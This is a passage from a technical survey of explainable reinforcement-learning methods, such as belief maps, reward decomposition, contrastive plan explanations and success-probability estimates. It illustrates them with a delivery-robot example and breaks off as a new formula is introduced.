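Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that no general method can use an already trained agent's Q-values to work out what it expects to happen. Their proof relies on an example with two equally good paths.

The same argument works for the delivery robot. Suppose it can reach its destination through the kitchen or through the laboratory, and both ways are worth 90 points. The Q-value of leaving the mail room is then 90 whether the robot always goes through the kitchen, always goes through the laboratory, or alternates between them. All its other Q-values are also the same in the three cases. A method that uses only Q-values must therefore give the same answer each time, so it cannot be right in all three.

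Yau and colleagues concluded that the agent has to collect the missing information during training. Their remedy is a belief map, *H*, which records how often the agent expects to be in each state and take each action there. The agent updates it together with the Q-values. After taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in *s′*, it makes the change

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a')-H(s,a)\right]$$

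Here *a′* is the action with the highest Q-value in *s′*, the learning rate α sets the size of the change, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The update has the same form as in Q-learning, but it adds one visit where Q-learning adds a reward. The entries are discounted visit counts like Khan's, except that the agent learns them from experience without needing the transition probabilities.

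If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the agent's Q-value. Unlike a separate simulation, the map therefore accounts for the number the agent used to choose. For the robot, the map would show whether the 90 points came from a route through the kitchen or the laboratory.

The guarantee holds only when the agent stores its values in tables. Agents that use deep neural networks approximate both quantities, so the two may no longer match. The size of the belief map is another obstacle. A robot with 100 positions and four actions has 400 Q-values, but its belief map has 400 entries for each of them, or 160,000 in all. For larger tasks, Yau and colleagues suggest learning the map over concepts. Ten concepts would reduce the robot's map to 4,000 entries, but somebody would again have to choose the vocabulary.

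In a published review of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS noted that the paper's proof is a single counterexample. It shows that the agent's expectations can't always be recovered, which is weaker than showing that they never can be. For example, if the kitchen were worth 91 points and the laboratory 90, anyone with a map of the building could work out where the robot would go. The result still rules out a general method that relies on Q-values alone, and a supervisor who saw only those values would not have the map.

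The same reviewer also asked why one shouldn't just run the trained agent forward and record where it goes. Simulation would answer the question about the kitchen and the laboratory. A belief map adds something only if the agent's expectations differ from what will happen, for example because somebody blocked the kitchen after training. The map would still show the robot going through the kitchen, while an up-to-date simulation would show it stuck at the door. An engineer would want both, because the difference between them shows what the agent has failed to learn. NeurIPS's overall review described this mismatch as a major assumption that the paper should have stated at the start and tested in the real world.

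Yau and colleagues use the term "intended outcomes" loosely, for everything in a belief map. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter definition: an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided it were guaranteed to bring that outcome about. By this test, the robot on route A intends to deliver the parcel. It expects to disturb two offices but does not intend to, because a guarantee of disturbing them would not make another route any better for the robot. A belief map includes both kinds of outcome but does not mark which are intended.

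Watching an agent's behaviour also avoids the limits of Q-values. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a model built from partial observations of an agent's actions and surroundings. People can use it to find out what the agent currently wants to do, such as deliver soup, and how it plans to do it, without retraining the agent. However, the model can only generalise from what its builders have observed. If a robot has never encountered a blocked kitchen, they have little evidence of what it would do there.

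### Forecasts for each moment

Belief maps add up visits over the whole future, so they show that the robot expects to cross an office but not when. Ruggeri and colleagues restore the timing. Their method estimates an expected future outcome for each step up to a fixed limit:

$$F_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,o_h \mid s,\ a\,\right]$$

Here $o_h$ measures whatever the user cares about, *h* steps after the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy π. If $o_h$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the result is the probability of the event at that step. For route A, a supervisor might see that the robot will certainly be in a private office in minutes three and six, has a 10% chance of a collision in minute five, and will deliver the parcel in minute eight. The estimate now includes the collision because it covers all possible paths, not just the most likely one.

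The agent learns these forecasts from experience, without a transition model. It builds each forecast from the next shorter one. For example, if each step takes a minute, the agent bases its five-minute forecast on the four-minute forecast it will make after the next step. It therefore doesn't need to simulate a chain of states, though errors in the short forecasts can still affect the longer ones.

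Separate forecasts do not show how events depend on one another. If the robot usually arrives late after a collision, the supervisor would see the chance of a collision and the chance of lateness, but not the link between them. If an event can happen more than once, adding up its probabilities at each step gives the expected number of times it happens, not the chance that it happens at all. The forecasts also have to stop after some number of steps, and they can miss serious events beyond that point. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 100 steps can change the Q-value by at most 0.12, even though a fall down the stairs on step 101 does as much damage as one on step 1.

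Larger systems are starting to include these methods. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lists temporal decomposition, belief maps and forward simulation as the ways to obtain an agent's expected outcome. It also describes a program that matches a user's plain-language question to a suitable explanation tool.

In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) train an agent to choose actions and also to predict a short text about its own position, inventory, goals and immediate progress. The environment's rules generate the correct text, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Across 60 tasks with rare rewards, this additional training let agents solve complex environments where standard reinforcement learning failed outright. A designer might therefore adopt the method for performance alone and get the readable text as well.

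The text mostly describes the present, so a supervisor could learn from it where the robot is and what it is trying to reach, but not that there is a 10% chance of a collision at the next corner. Nasir and colleagues describe the text as a readable account of the agent's beliefs. That is plausible because the text and the actions come from the same network, but an agent could learn to predict the right words and still choose its actions on other grounds. Researchers could test this by changing the part of the network that produces a phrase such as "next to the goal" and checking whether the agent's actions also change.

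## How can a planner show what it gains and gives up?

A list of expected events describes only one plan. To judge the delivery robot's choice of route B, a supervisor also needs to know how route A would have turned out and which differences between the routes determined the choice. An answer to a question such as "why route B rather than route A?" is called a contrastive explanation, and the rejected option is called the foil.

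### Splitting the value by type of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent to learn a separate Q-function for each type of reward. The agent adds up the parts to choose an action:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, a program subtracts the parts one by one:

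$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Each difference is a reason for the choice if it is positive and against it if it is negative. Route B's lead of 6.6 points consists of −5 for time, +1.6 for collisions and +10 for private offices. The delivery itself adds nothing to the lead, because both routes complete it.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) notes that earlier researchers split rewards into parts to speed up learning. The idea of showing those parts to people came later.

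A supervisor can easily read three differences, but some agents have more than ten types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list. Their program adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, then lists its advantages from the largest down until they outweigh that total. Route B loses 5 points for time, its only disadvantage, and the 10 points it gains for avoiding private offices outweigh that loss. The program then lists the fewest disadvantages that would outweigh the listed advantages if any one of those advantages were removed. Here, that is the time. The supervisor would read that avoiding the offices outweighs the slower trip.

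Khan's proof for the same route left out the 13 minutes. The newer version includes them because it uses the agent's actual predictions about the disadvantages instead of assuming the worst about whatever it omits. But it leaves out the collisions. The agent is five times as likely to hit something on Route A, which a supervisor who has just loaded a tray of glassware would want to know, but the designer's penalty of 20 points makes that difference too small to be listed.

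### Parts that belong to different plans

The parts are useful only if they all describe the same future. An earlier training method, HRA, learns each part as if its reward were the only one that counted. Suppose the delivery robot can also wait at the mail-room door for a minute. HRA calculates the time part as if the robot will then take route A, but the collision and office parts as if it will take route B. Waiting therefore scores 100 − 9 − 0.4 − 0 = 90.6 points, more than either real route. The robot would wait, do the same calculation a minute later, and wait again.

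Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent in a small grid world stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the part of the agent's expected reward for gold included gold bars it could still have collected elsewhere.

Their remedy is to find the best next action for the total and use it to update every part:

$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a'),\qquad Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\right]$$

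Here $r_c$ is the reward of type *c* that the agent has just received. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each part converges to the correct value for the best policy when the agent stores its values in tables and keeps trying every action. The proof does not cover neural networks.

If the parts are correct, they can show a designer what the total doesn't. In a simulated moon landing, the reward included 100 points for a safe landing, a 100-point penalty for a crash, penalties for using fuel, and shaping bonuses for speed, angle and distance from the pad. Close to the pad, where crashing should have been the main concern, the bonuses for speed and distance almost entirely decided whether the agent fired its main engine. Bonuses that follow the rule of Ng, Harada and Russell shift the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so they would cancel out when one action's Q-value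 is subtracted from another's. A large difference between actions in a bonus part therefore suggests that the bonuses are changing the policy, or that the agent has learned the wrong values.

In the HRA version of the lander, some types of reward that could only deduct points had large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the algorithm that adjusts the network during training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy alongside their value estimates, and uses it to help designers find out why training goes wrong.

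This kind of explanation is less useful to a supervisor, because every part is still in reward points. The +10 for privacy could mean two offices at 5 points each or ten offices at 1 point each, and all three figures would change if the designer rescaled the rewards. It also leaves out timing. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out that such an explanation can contrast coins with treasure chests but does not show when the agent expects to collect either.

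### Keeping each concern in its own unit

Sukkerd and colleagues put off the conversion into points. For each quality attribute *i*, the designer supplies a function $QA_i(s,a)$ that gives the expected amount one action adds, such as the minutes it takes. The planner minimises a weighted total of these amounts:

$$C(s,a)=\sum_i k_i\,QA_i(s,a),\qquad k_i>0$$

Because the functions stay separate, the planner can also add up each attribute over the whole trip, the same way it calculates a value. The table shows these totals for the delivery robot.

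| | Route A | Route B | Change with route B | Points per unit | Effect on route B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 8 minutes | 13 minutes | 5 minutes more | −1 | −5 |
| Expected collisions | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 fewer | −20 | +1.6 |
| Private offices crossed | 2 | 0 | 2 fewer | −5 | +10 |

Reward decomposition produces the last column. Sukkerd's method focuses on the changes in minutes, collisions and offices, which a supervisor can check against a watch or a map.

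The wording depends on the kind of attribute. Collisions are events, so the planner reports their expected number. Time has a standard measurement, so the planner reports the expected minutes. For intrusiveness, it reports the number of locations at each degree of intrusiveness instead of adding up penalties. If a semi-private lounge added 1 point and a private office added 3, a total of 6 could mean two offices or six lounges.

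A template then turns the comparison into sentences. Filled in for the two routes, it would read roughly as follows:

> I could reduce the expected travel time by 5 minutes by taking route A instead. However, this would increase the expected number of collisions by 0.08 and make me very intrusive at 2 locations. I decided not to do that because the shorter trip is not worth the extra collisions and intrusiveness.

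If no other plan could improve an attribute, the report says that its value is already the best possible.

The template's last sentence groups the losses together, so the supervisor cannot tell that the offices alone outweigh the five minutes and the collisions alone do not. That matters at night, when the office penalty has no purpose. Sukkerd's full explanation also covers how each attribute contributes to the total cost, which would show the supervisor this difference if they read that far. In any such report, I would put each change in its own unit beside its effect on the choice, since these are the two most useful columns of the table.

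### Letting the supervisor name the alternative

So far, route A has been the foil because it was the only alternative. In a real building, the robot could reach its destination in thousands of ways, so a person or program has to pick one worth comparing with the planner's choice.

The supervisor may already have one in mind. In the grid task of van der Waa and colleagues, a user might ask why the agent moves up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall. To answer, their program builds a policy that tries to follow the user's suggestion. It adds a second value function, $Q_I$, which rewards the suggested actions, to the one the agent has learned, $Q_t$:

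$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

The bonus is large enough to make the suggested action win at first, but it fades as the agent gets further from its present state. At distance *d* its weight is

$$w=e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

so it has fallen to 37% at distance σ and to about 2% at twice that distance. The agent may also depart from the suggestion if another action brings more reward in the long run. Van der Waa and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the simulation then shows what the agent would really do after a push in the suggested direction.

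It can also mean that the supervisor gets an answer about a different plan. Suppose the supervisor suggests route A, which crosses offices in minutes three and six, and σ corresponds to two minutes of travel. The bonus has almost gone by minute four, so the robot may return to the corridor, if it can, and avoid the second office. The supervisor would then read a comparison with a route that crosses only one office, and could easily mistake that route for route A.

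In its basic form, the comparison lists only the consequences of the agent's plan that the foil lacks, so it would omit the offices on route A, which belong to the foil. A longer form lists the consequences unique to each plan. In both forms, the program checks whether something happens, not how much, so it would omit a collision warning that applied to both routes even if one route were far more dangerous.

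The method in Sarwar's *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025) follows the user's question more strictly. Hybrid systems combine separate actions with continuous change. A car, for example, switches between accelerating and braking while its speed varies smoothly. Sarwar's program adds the user's condition to a copy of the planning model and plans again, so any valid new plan meets the condition. The user can ask it to replace an action, delay it, ban it or limit how often it occurs.

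If the planner finds no such plan, the supervisor's idea may still be possible, because no general procedure can decide whether a plan exists for a hybrid system. Sarwar therefore adds a separate analysis that can prove, within a bound, that no plan exists. If the planner does find a plan, the program compares it with the original on measures the planner can supply, such as duration and number of actions. Those measures alone would make route A look better than route B and would omit the reasons for rejecting route A.

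A supervisor can only ask about alternatives they think of, whichever program builds the foil. A supervisor who asks why the robot doesn't take the half-hour route by the loading bay will get a convincing defence of route B and still not know that route A exists.

### Searching for a plan that improves one concern

Sukkerd's planner looks for the alternatives itself, among plans that are Pareto-optimal. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no objective can be improved without making another worse. The full set of these plans is the Pareto frontier. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) explains that objectives may be aligned, in which case a single policy is best whatever the user's priorities and there is no trade-off to report.

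For each attribute *i*, the planner searches for a plan that does better on that attribute and as well as possible on the rest. In outline, it solves

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{s,a}x_{sa}\,C^{(i)}(s,a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{s,a}x_{sa}\,QA_i(s,a)\le\theta_i$$

Here $x_{sa}$ is the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, much like the visit counts of Khan and Yau but without discounting. The cost $C^{(i)}$ keeps the weights of the other attributes and gives attribute *i* only a small weight. The limit $\theta_i$ is the present amount minus a minimum improvement. Further constraints ensure that the counts describe a trip from the start to the goal, with only one action for each state. Without that last condition, the solution might be to toss a coin between two routes. Sukkerd and colleagues rule out such plans because the robot makes the trip only once and random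 plans are harder to describe.

Which alternative the supervisor sees depends on the size of the minimum improvement. Suppose the building also has a route E, which takes 10 minutes, has a 4% collision risk and crosses one private office. It is worth 84.2 points, between route A's 80 and route B's 86.6. If the planner looks for a trip at least one minute shorter than route B, it finds route E, which is slower than route A but has a lower collision risk and crosses fewer private offices. If it looks for a trip at least four minutes shorter, only route A qualifies.

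Sukkerd and colleagues warn against very small improvements, because a supervisor learns little from comparing two nearly identical plans. They also suggest a soft limit, which the planner may exceed at a penalty as long as the alternative still beats the present plan. If a designer asked for a trip six minutes shorter and no route met that limit, a soft limit would let the planner offer route A or route E instead of nothing.

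Either choice leaves something out. A supervisor who would accept one office but not two, and who sees only route A as the alternative to route B, will approve route B without learning of the compromise. The search also covers only the attributes the designer declared, so it can miss a blocked fire exit, as Khan's program can.

Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, offer the user several routes at once, which they say is rare in this field. Their method divides the map into corridors and trains a policy for each one, with rewards for staying inside it. It keeps the policies whose expected reward is at least a chosen fraction of the best policy's. The user also learns how flexible the situation is, since a robot on a narrow ledge will have few alternatives and one in an open hall will have many. They also derive a minimum probability that the robot gets through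 the corridor. Without it, a policy that succeeded 1% of the time could be kept if the reward for success were large enough.

The test for a near-best plan compares percentages of utility, which change when the designer adds a constant to every total. The method requires rewards that are never negative, so the designer would have to make a shift of this kind before using it on the delivery robot. The corridors also guarantee only that the routes have different shapes, so two routes might still take equally long and disturb the same number of people.

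### Changing a single action

A simpler way to create an alternative is to change the agent's next move and see what follows. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, do this with COViz, a program that makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for a fixed number of steps. They used seven steps for an agent driving among other cars on a simulated motorway. The user watches a video in which a red outline of the car separates from the real one to show the alternative.

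COViz chooses which moments to show by comparing the values of the two states that the agent reaches at the end. A large gap means that the change of action had a lasting effect. When Amitai and colleagues instead selected moments by the gap in Q-values between actions, the agents went straight back to their original path and the two videos were almost the same. They acknowledge that a single change is often negligible or easy to reverse, and suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions in future.

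The same thing would happen to the delivery robot if it could turn round in the corridor. If it were forced to set off along route A, it would go that way for one minute. Under its usual policy, it would then turn back and take route B, because route B would still be worth more even after the trip back. The alternative video would show a 15-minute trip through the corridor instead of a full trip along route A.

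Reward decomposition has the same weakness. Each Q-value assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after the first move. If turning is allowed, the two first moves would differ by 2 points for time and nothing for collisions or offices. The supervisor would read that the robot turned away from route A to save two minutes, when route A is five minutes faster. That explanation matches the Q-values but misrepresents the trade-off. Sukkerd's comparison avoids this problem because it contrasts complete plans.

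COViz and reward decomposition complement each other. In the motorway example, COViz's video shows where the car ends up, while the bars from reward decomposition show whether the agent prioritises speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Amitai and colleagues therefore designed a version that displays both the video and the bars.

Comparing the agent's choice with the second-best action at least sets it against a serious alternative. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, instead measure an action's "responsibility" by how far its value exceeds the lowest value available in the same state. If the mail room had a third exit worth only 40 points, route B would score 46.6 on this measure and route A 40. Choosing route B would look like an important decision even if the other good option were only a point behind. Their explanations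 also give reasons without amounts. For example, one says that the robot moves east because this leads to the shortest route, but a supervisor could not tell from this whether the robot saves ten seconds or ten minutes.

A habit that recurs throughout a trip is more than one action but less than a complete plan. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) look for such habits in agents with several objectives. They say explanations for these agents are still scarce. One of their test agents controls a simulated running robot that must balance speed against energy use. Long leaps make the robot faster but use more energy, while short strides save energy but make it slower.

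TREX cuts recordings of the agent into 20-step pieces and groups similar ones. It trains one imitation of the agent on all the pieces and others that each leave out a different group, then compares how they perform. If leaving out a group makes the robot slower but saves energy, the behaviour in that group was part of the trade-off between speed and energy. If both speed and energy use get worse, the cause may be poor training data. Because TREX compares imitations, its results apply to the original agent only to the extent that the imitations resemble it.

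### Choosing from predictions that people can read

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, criticise van der Waa's method because its explanations are not tied to the calculation behind the agent's choices. Their own agent has to calculate its Q-values from predictions that people can read. One neural network predicts the future totals of features that the designer has chosen, such as energy use or time spent in a certain area. A second network, the combining function $\hat C$, turns those predictions into a Q-value:

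$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\hat Q_F(s,a)$ is the list of predicted totals if the agent takes action *a* and then follows its policy. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the types of reward and the combining function adds them.

A neural network can also learn that the second office a robot crosses annoys people more than the first. This makes the agent more flexible but harder to explain, because crossing an office no longer carries a fixed penalty. Lin and colleagues give each feature a weight for each pair of actions compared. The weight is the average slope of the combining function with respect to that feature as the predictions move in a straight line from those of the rejected action to those of the chosen one. Multiplying the difference in each feature's prediction by its weight and adding the results gives exactly the gap in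 Q-values. They call an explanation with this property sound.

Weights from a sound explanation can still be wrong for other routes. Suppose the penalty for crossing *n* offices is $2.5n^2$ points. The penalty for two offices is then 10 points, so comparing routes A and B gives a weight of 5 per office, but the real penalty on a route through one office would be 2.5. The predicted totals may also be discounted, like Khan's counts. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a 13-minute trip would be reported as 12.2 minutes.

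The readable predictions did not reduce performance much in the tasks Lin and colleagues tried. Their agents did as well as standard ones in the moon landing and in Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart along a short track to keep a pole upright. In a strategy game called Tug of War, an agent with 17 features beat its training opponent nearly every time.

The explanations also exposed mistakes. When the cart was near the right-hand end of the track, the agent pushed it left, and the explanation gave the cart's position as the main reason. When Lin and colleagues gave the agent the mirror image of this situation, it pushed left again, which would take the cart off the track, and the explanation gave the pole's angle as the main reason. The agent had not learned that the left-hand end was dangerous.

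In Tug of War, the agent faced a large attack on its bottom base from an opponent it had not trained against. It had enough money to defend itself but bought one cheap building and lost. The agent had predicted that the alternative would protect the base. The explanation showed that it gave more weight to the damage it expected to do later at the top of the map. The fault lay in how it weighed the two outcomes, probably because it had never lost to such an attack in training. A report that listed only the outcomes of its chosen move would not have shown this.

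## How can a planner say how likely it is to succeed or to meet expectations?

A supervisor who approves fifty deliveries a day will not want to compare routes for each one. A single figure is quicker to read, if it means something outside the reward function. Researchers have developed two such figures. One is the probability that the task will succeed, and the other is an outcome assessment, which rates how well the predicted results meet a threshold the user chooses.

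### Counting successes and learning them

Cruz and colleagues wanted a robot to report a 73.6% chance of reaching its goal instead of a Q-value of −0.181. They compared three ways for a learning agent to get such a percentage. In their main test, a simulated robot crosses a floor of six rooms to reach a table. Two mirror-image paths lead to it, and each of the four rooms in between has an exit that ends the attempt in failure.

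The memory-based method keeps count. For each action *a* in each room *s*, the agent records how often it has taken the action, $T_t$, and how many of those occasions belonged to an attempt that reached the table, $T_s$:

$$P_s(s,a)=\frac{T_s(s,a)}{T_t(s,a)}$$

After 50 attempts, the estimates for the first room were 48% for going left, 70% for going right and 64% for staying put. The two paths are mirror images, so the gap between left and right shows only which path had more practice, and a supervisor can't learn anything about the building from it.

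The count covers all of training, so early failures are never dropped. An agent that failed its first 60 attempts and succeeded in the next 240 would still report an 80% chance of success, even though it had stopped failing. Cruz's team also worried that storage would grow with every attempt. However, their published algorithm empties its list of steps at the start of each attempt and otherwise needs only two counters per action, so storage is a minor concern for a small building.

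The learning-based method keeps a second table beside the Q-values. After each move the agent updates its estimate ℙ:

$$\mathbb{P}(s,a)\leftarrow\mathbb{P}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\varphi+\mathbb{P}(s',a')-\mathbb{P}(s,a)\right]$$

Here *φ* is 1 if the move completes the task and 0 otherwise, *a′* is the action the agent takes next, and α is the learning rate. This is the ordinary update for a Q-value with two changes: *φ* replaces the reward, and the discount factor is 1. The table is therefore a value function whose only reward is success. Since the task can succeed only once, the total reward of any attempt is either 1 or 0, and the average of those totals is the probability of success:

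$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \varphi_{t+1}\,\middle|\,s,a\right]=\Pr(\text{success}\mid s,a)$$

The separate table lets the designer add penalties and shaping bonuses to the real reward without changing the percentage. However, the table starts at zero, so a supervisor who reads 0% early in training cannot tell whether the action always fails or the agent has never tried it.

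The estimate also reflects the agent's behaviour in training, including any exploratory moves. In the version of the task where every move worked as intended, the learned estimates levelled off near 90% after 300 attempts. The robot could fail there only by walking out of an exit, so the 10% shortfall must come from its behaviour during training or from estimates that had not finished rising.

### A percentage made from a Q-value

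The introspection-based method needs no extra storage, because it converts the Q-value itself. It assumes a task with one reward, $R^T$, at the end. Discounting multiplies that reward by γ for each step of delay, so an agent that knows its Q-value can work out roughly how many steps, *n*, separate it from the goal:

$$Q(s,a)\approx R^T\gamma^{\,n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx\log_{\gamma}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T}$$

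A further formula turns this distance into a percentage:

$$\hat P_s=(1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T}+1\right)$$

The program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The designer supplies σ, the share of moves that may go astray by chance. If σ is 0, the final reward is 1 and the Q-value is 0.621, the logarithm is −0.207. Half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives an estimate of 0.897, or 89.7%.

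This calculation does not measure how often the robot succeeds. Cruz and colleagues chose the constants to make the curve fit the behaviour of the other two methods. With a discount factor of 0.9, each further step lowers the estimate by about 2.3 percentage points, however safe the step is. Suppose the delivery robot were certain to arrive and its only reward were 100 points on arrival. It would report an 82% chance of success for route A, which takes eight minutes, and 70% for route B, which takes thirteen. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would report 98% and 97%.

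Penalties make the result even harder to interpret. The delivery robot's real values, 86.6 and 80, convert to 96.9% for route B and 95.2% for route A. Neither figure matches the chance of delivery, which is 100% on either route, or the chance of a collision-free trip (98% and 90%), though both look believable. If the designer added the shaping bonuses that lower both values by 50 points, the robot would report 78% and 74% for the same trips.

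In the room task, the introspection-based estimates typically differed from the memory-based counts by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the learned estimates by 10 to 13. Cruz and colleagues concluded that both are reasonable substitutes for the counts. I find this agreement weak support for introspection, since its formula was built to resemble the counts, and the counts lag behind what the agent can do. Of the three methods, only the learned table estimates the right quantity for the agent's current behaviour, and it needs only a second table of the same size.

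### Where the published percentages came from

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, showed percentages like these to 228 people, and non-experts rated them as far more useful than Q-values. They report that the figures came from the memory-based and introspection-based methods, but not which method produced which figure. Recalculating the figures mostly settles this. The fourth column below assumes a final reward of 1 on the island and in the rooms. For the robot arm, which sorts six objects, it uses 3, the total reward for a flawless run.

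| Task and action | Q-value | Published chance of success | Introspection formula | Likely method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island, go east | −0.411 | 65.6% | no result | memory |
| Island, go south | 0.181 | 73.6% | 62.9% | memory |
| Rooms, go right | 0.621 | 89.7% | 89.7% | introspection |
| Rooms, go left | 0.744 | 95.8% | 93.6% | introspection |
| Arm, move right | 0.237 | 55.1% | 44.9% | introspection |
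| Arm, move left | 0.161 | 38.4% | 36.5% | introspection |
| Arm, grab an object | 0.465 | 60.8% | 59.5% | introspection |

The first island figure must come from counting, because a negative number has no logarithm. The 89.7% fits the formula exactly.

The 95.8% is the figure that doesn't fit. The earlier paper by Cruz and colleagues attributes it to introspection, but the formula would need a Q-value of about 0.824 to produce it. Averaging over several trained agents cannot explain the difference, because the average of their percentages is never higher than the percentage for their average Q-value. The remaining explanations are an error or a step in the calculation that neither paper reports. Participants who asked why the robot had not gone right therefore saw a gap of 6.1 percentage points instead of the 3.9 that the formula gives.

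None of the arm's figures fits the formula either. The arm's states were camera images, which rule out a table of counts, so introspection was the only one of the two methods available. The 55.1% for moving right is 100 minus the formula's 44.9, which suggests that somebody reported the chance of failure by mistake. There is also reason to doubt the arm's percentages apart from the arithmetic. An empty arm that moves left can move back, so it is hard to see why the move should lower the chance of success by more than 20 points compared with grabbing an object.

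### Choices that a chance of success cannot explain

The delivery robot is equally certain to deliver by either route, so even correct success probabilities could not explain why it chose route B. Similarly, by the end of training in the six rooms, the robot's estimated chance of reaching the table was about the same whether it went left, went right or stayed where it was. Without discounting, standing still does not lower the robot's chance of success, as long as it moves eventually.

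A narrower definition of success can give the routes different probabilities of success, but then the robot's explanation may be false. Cruz and colleagues suggest sentences in which the robot says it chose an action because that action had the highest probability of success. But the robot chooses by its Q-values and uses the probabilities only for explanation. With a ten-minute limit, for example, only route A could succeed, but the robot would still take route B. An accurate sentence would give the probability as a forecast, without presenting it as the reason for the choice.

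### Rating the forecast against a threshold

A chance of success treats a parcel that is one minute late the same as one that is an hour late. Outcome assessment also takes the size of the margin into account. It belongs to Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework from the University of Colorado Boulder in which a planner rates its own competence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe five factors: whether the planner has understood the user's intentions, whether its model matches the world, whether its method of finding a policy is good enough, whether the likely outcomes are favourable, and how it has fared on similar tasks. An earlier paper, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, worked out the third. Outcome assessment is the fourth, and it works in five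 steps:

1. The planner simulates the task many times under its policy and records a result *z* for each run, such as the finishing time. The program orders the results so that a higher *z* is better.
2. The user sets a threshold *z\**, the worst result they would accept.
3. The program calculates the upper partial moment, UPM, which is the average amount by which runs beat the threshold, with a zero for every run that does not. The lower partial moment, LPM, is the average shortfall.
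4. It divides one by the other and squeezes the ratio onto a fixed scale.
5. It attaches a verbal label to the score.

In their simplest form, the formulas for steps 3 and 4 are

$$\text{UPM}=\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*)P(z),\qquad \text{LPM}=\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)P(z)$$

$$I_O=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\log(\text{UPM}/\text{LPM})}}-1=\frac{\text{UPM}-\text{LPM}}{\text{UPM}+\text{LPM}}$$

The score runs from −1, when every run falls below the threshold, to 1, when every run beats it. Israelsen and colleagues took the ratio from finance, where analysts use it to judge investments. They also considered prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people weigh gains and losses, but its curves are hard to identify for each user.

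Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to reach its goal, with a 20% chance of taking 45 seconds and an 80% chance of taking 65. The early runs beat the deadline by 15 seconds, so UPM is 0.2 × 15 = 3. The late runs miss it by 5 seconds, so LPM is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The score is (3 − 4) / (3 + 4) = −0.14.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) divided the scale into five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", to test whether such reports lead people to rely on a robot as much as its ability warrants. A score of −0.14 falls under "fair", which they defined as an equal chance of exceeding and falling short of the user's expectations, yet this robot will be late four times out of five. The definition does not match the calculation, because a few large successes can balance many small failures in the score.

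The size of the margin doesn't matter to a user with a train to catch. For such cases, Israelsen and colleagues offer a version that compares only the probabilities on either side of the threshold. It gives (0.2 − 0.8) / (0.2 + 0.8) = −0.6, which is "bad". They acknowledge that the version with margins is ambiguous, since a moderately positive score can mean either likely small gains with a rare large loss or likely small losses with a rare large gain. The version with margins also gives the same score whatever the margins are when every run falls on the same side of the threshold, so a robot certain to arrive one second early gets the same top score as one certain to arrive half an hour early.

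The threshold is independent of the rewards by design, so a user can set it without knowing how the planner chooses. The score can therefore contradict the planner's choice. With a 12-minute deadline, the delivery robot's route A scores 1 and route B, which is certain to be a minute late, scores −1. The robot would still take route B, while rating it "very bad". A supervisor could learn from this that the designer's rewards conflict with the day's deadline.

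Even the best possible plan can score low if the task is hard. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a delivery vehicle that has to cross a road network without being caught. In one typical case, they ran the best possible policy 10,000 times. The vehicle was caught slightly more often than it made the delivery, and the score was negative. The score rose when they gave the vehicle a network with more escape routes.

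### A missing logarithm

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, use a scale from 0 to 1 and print a different formula:

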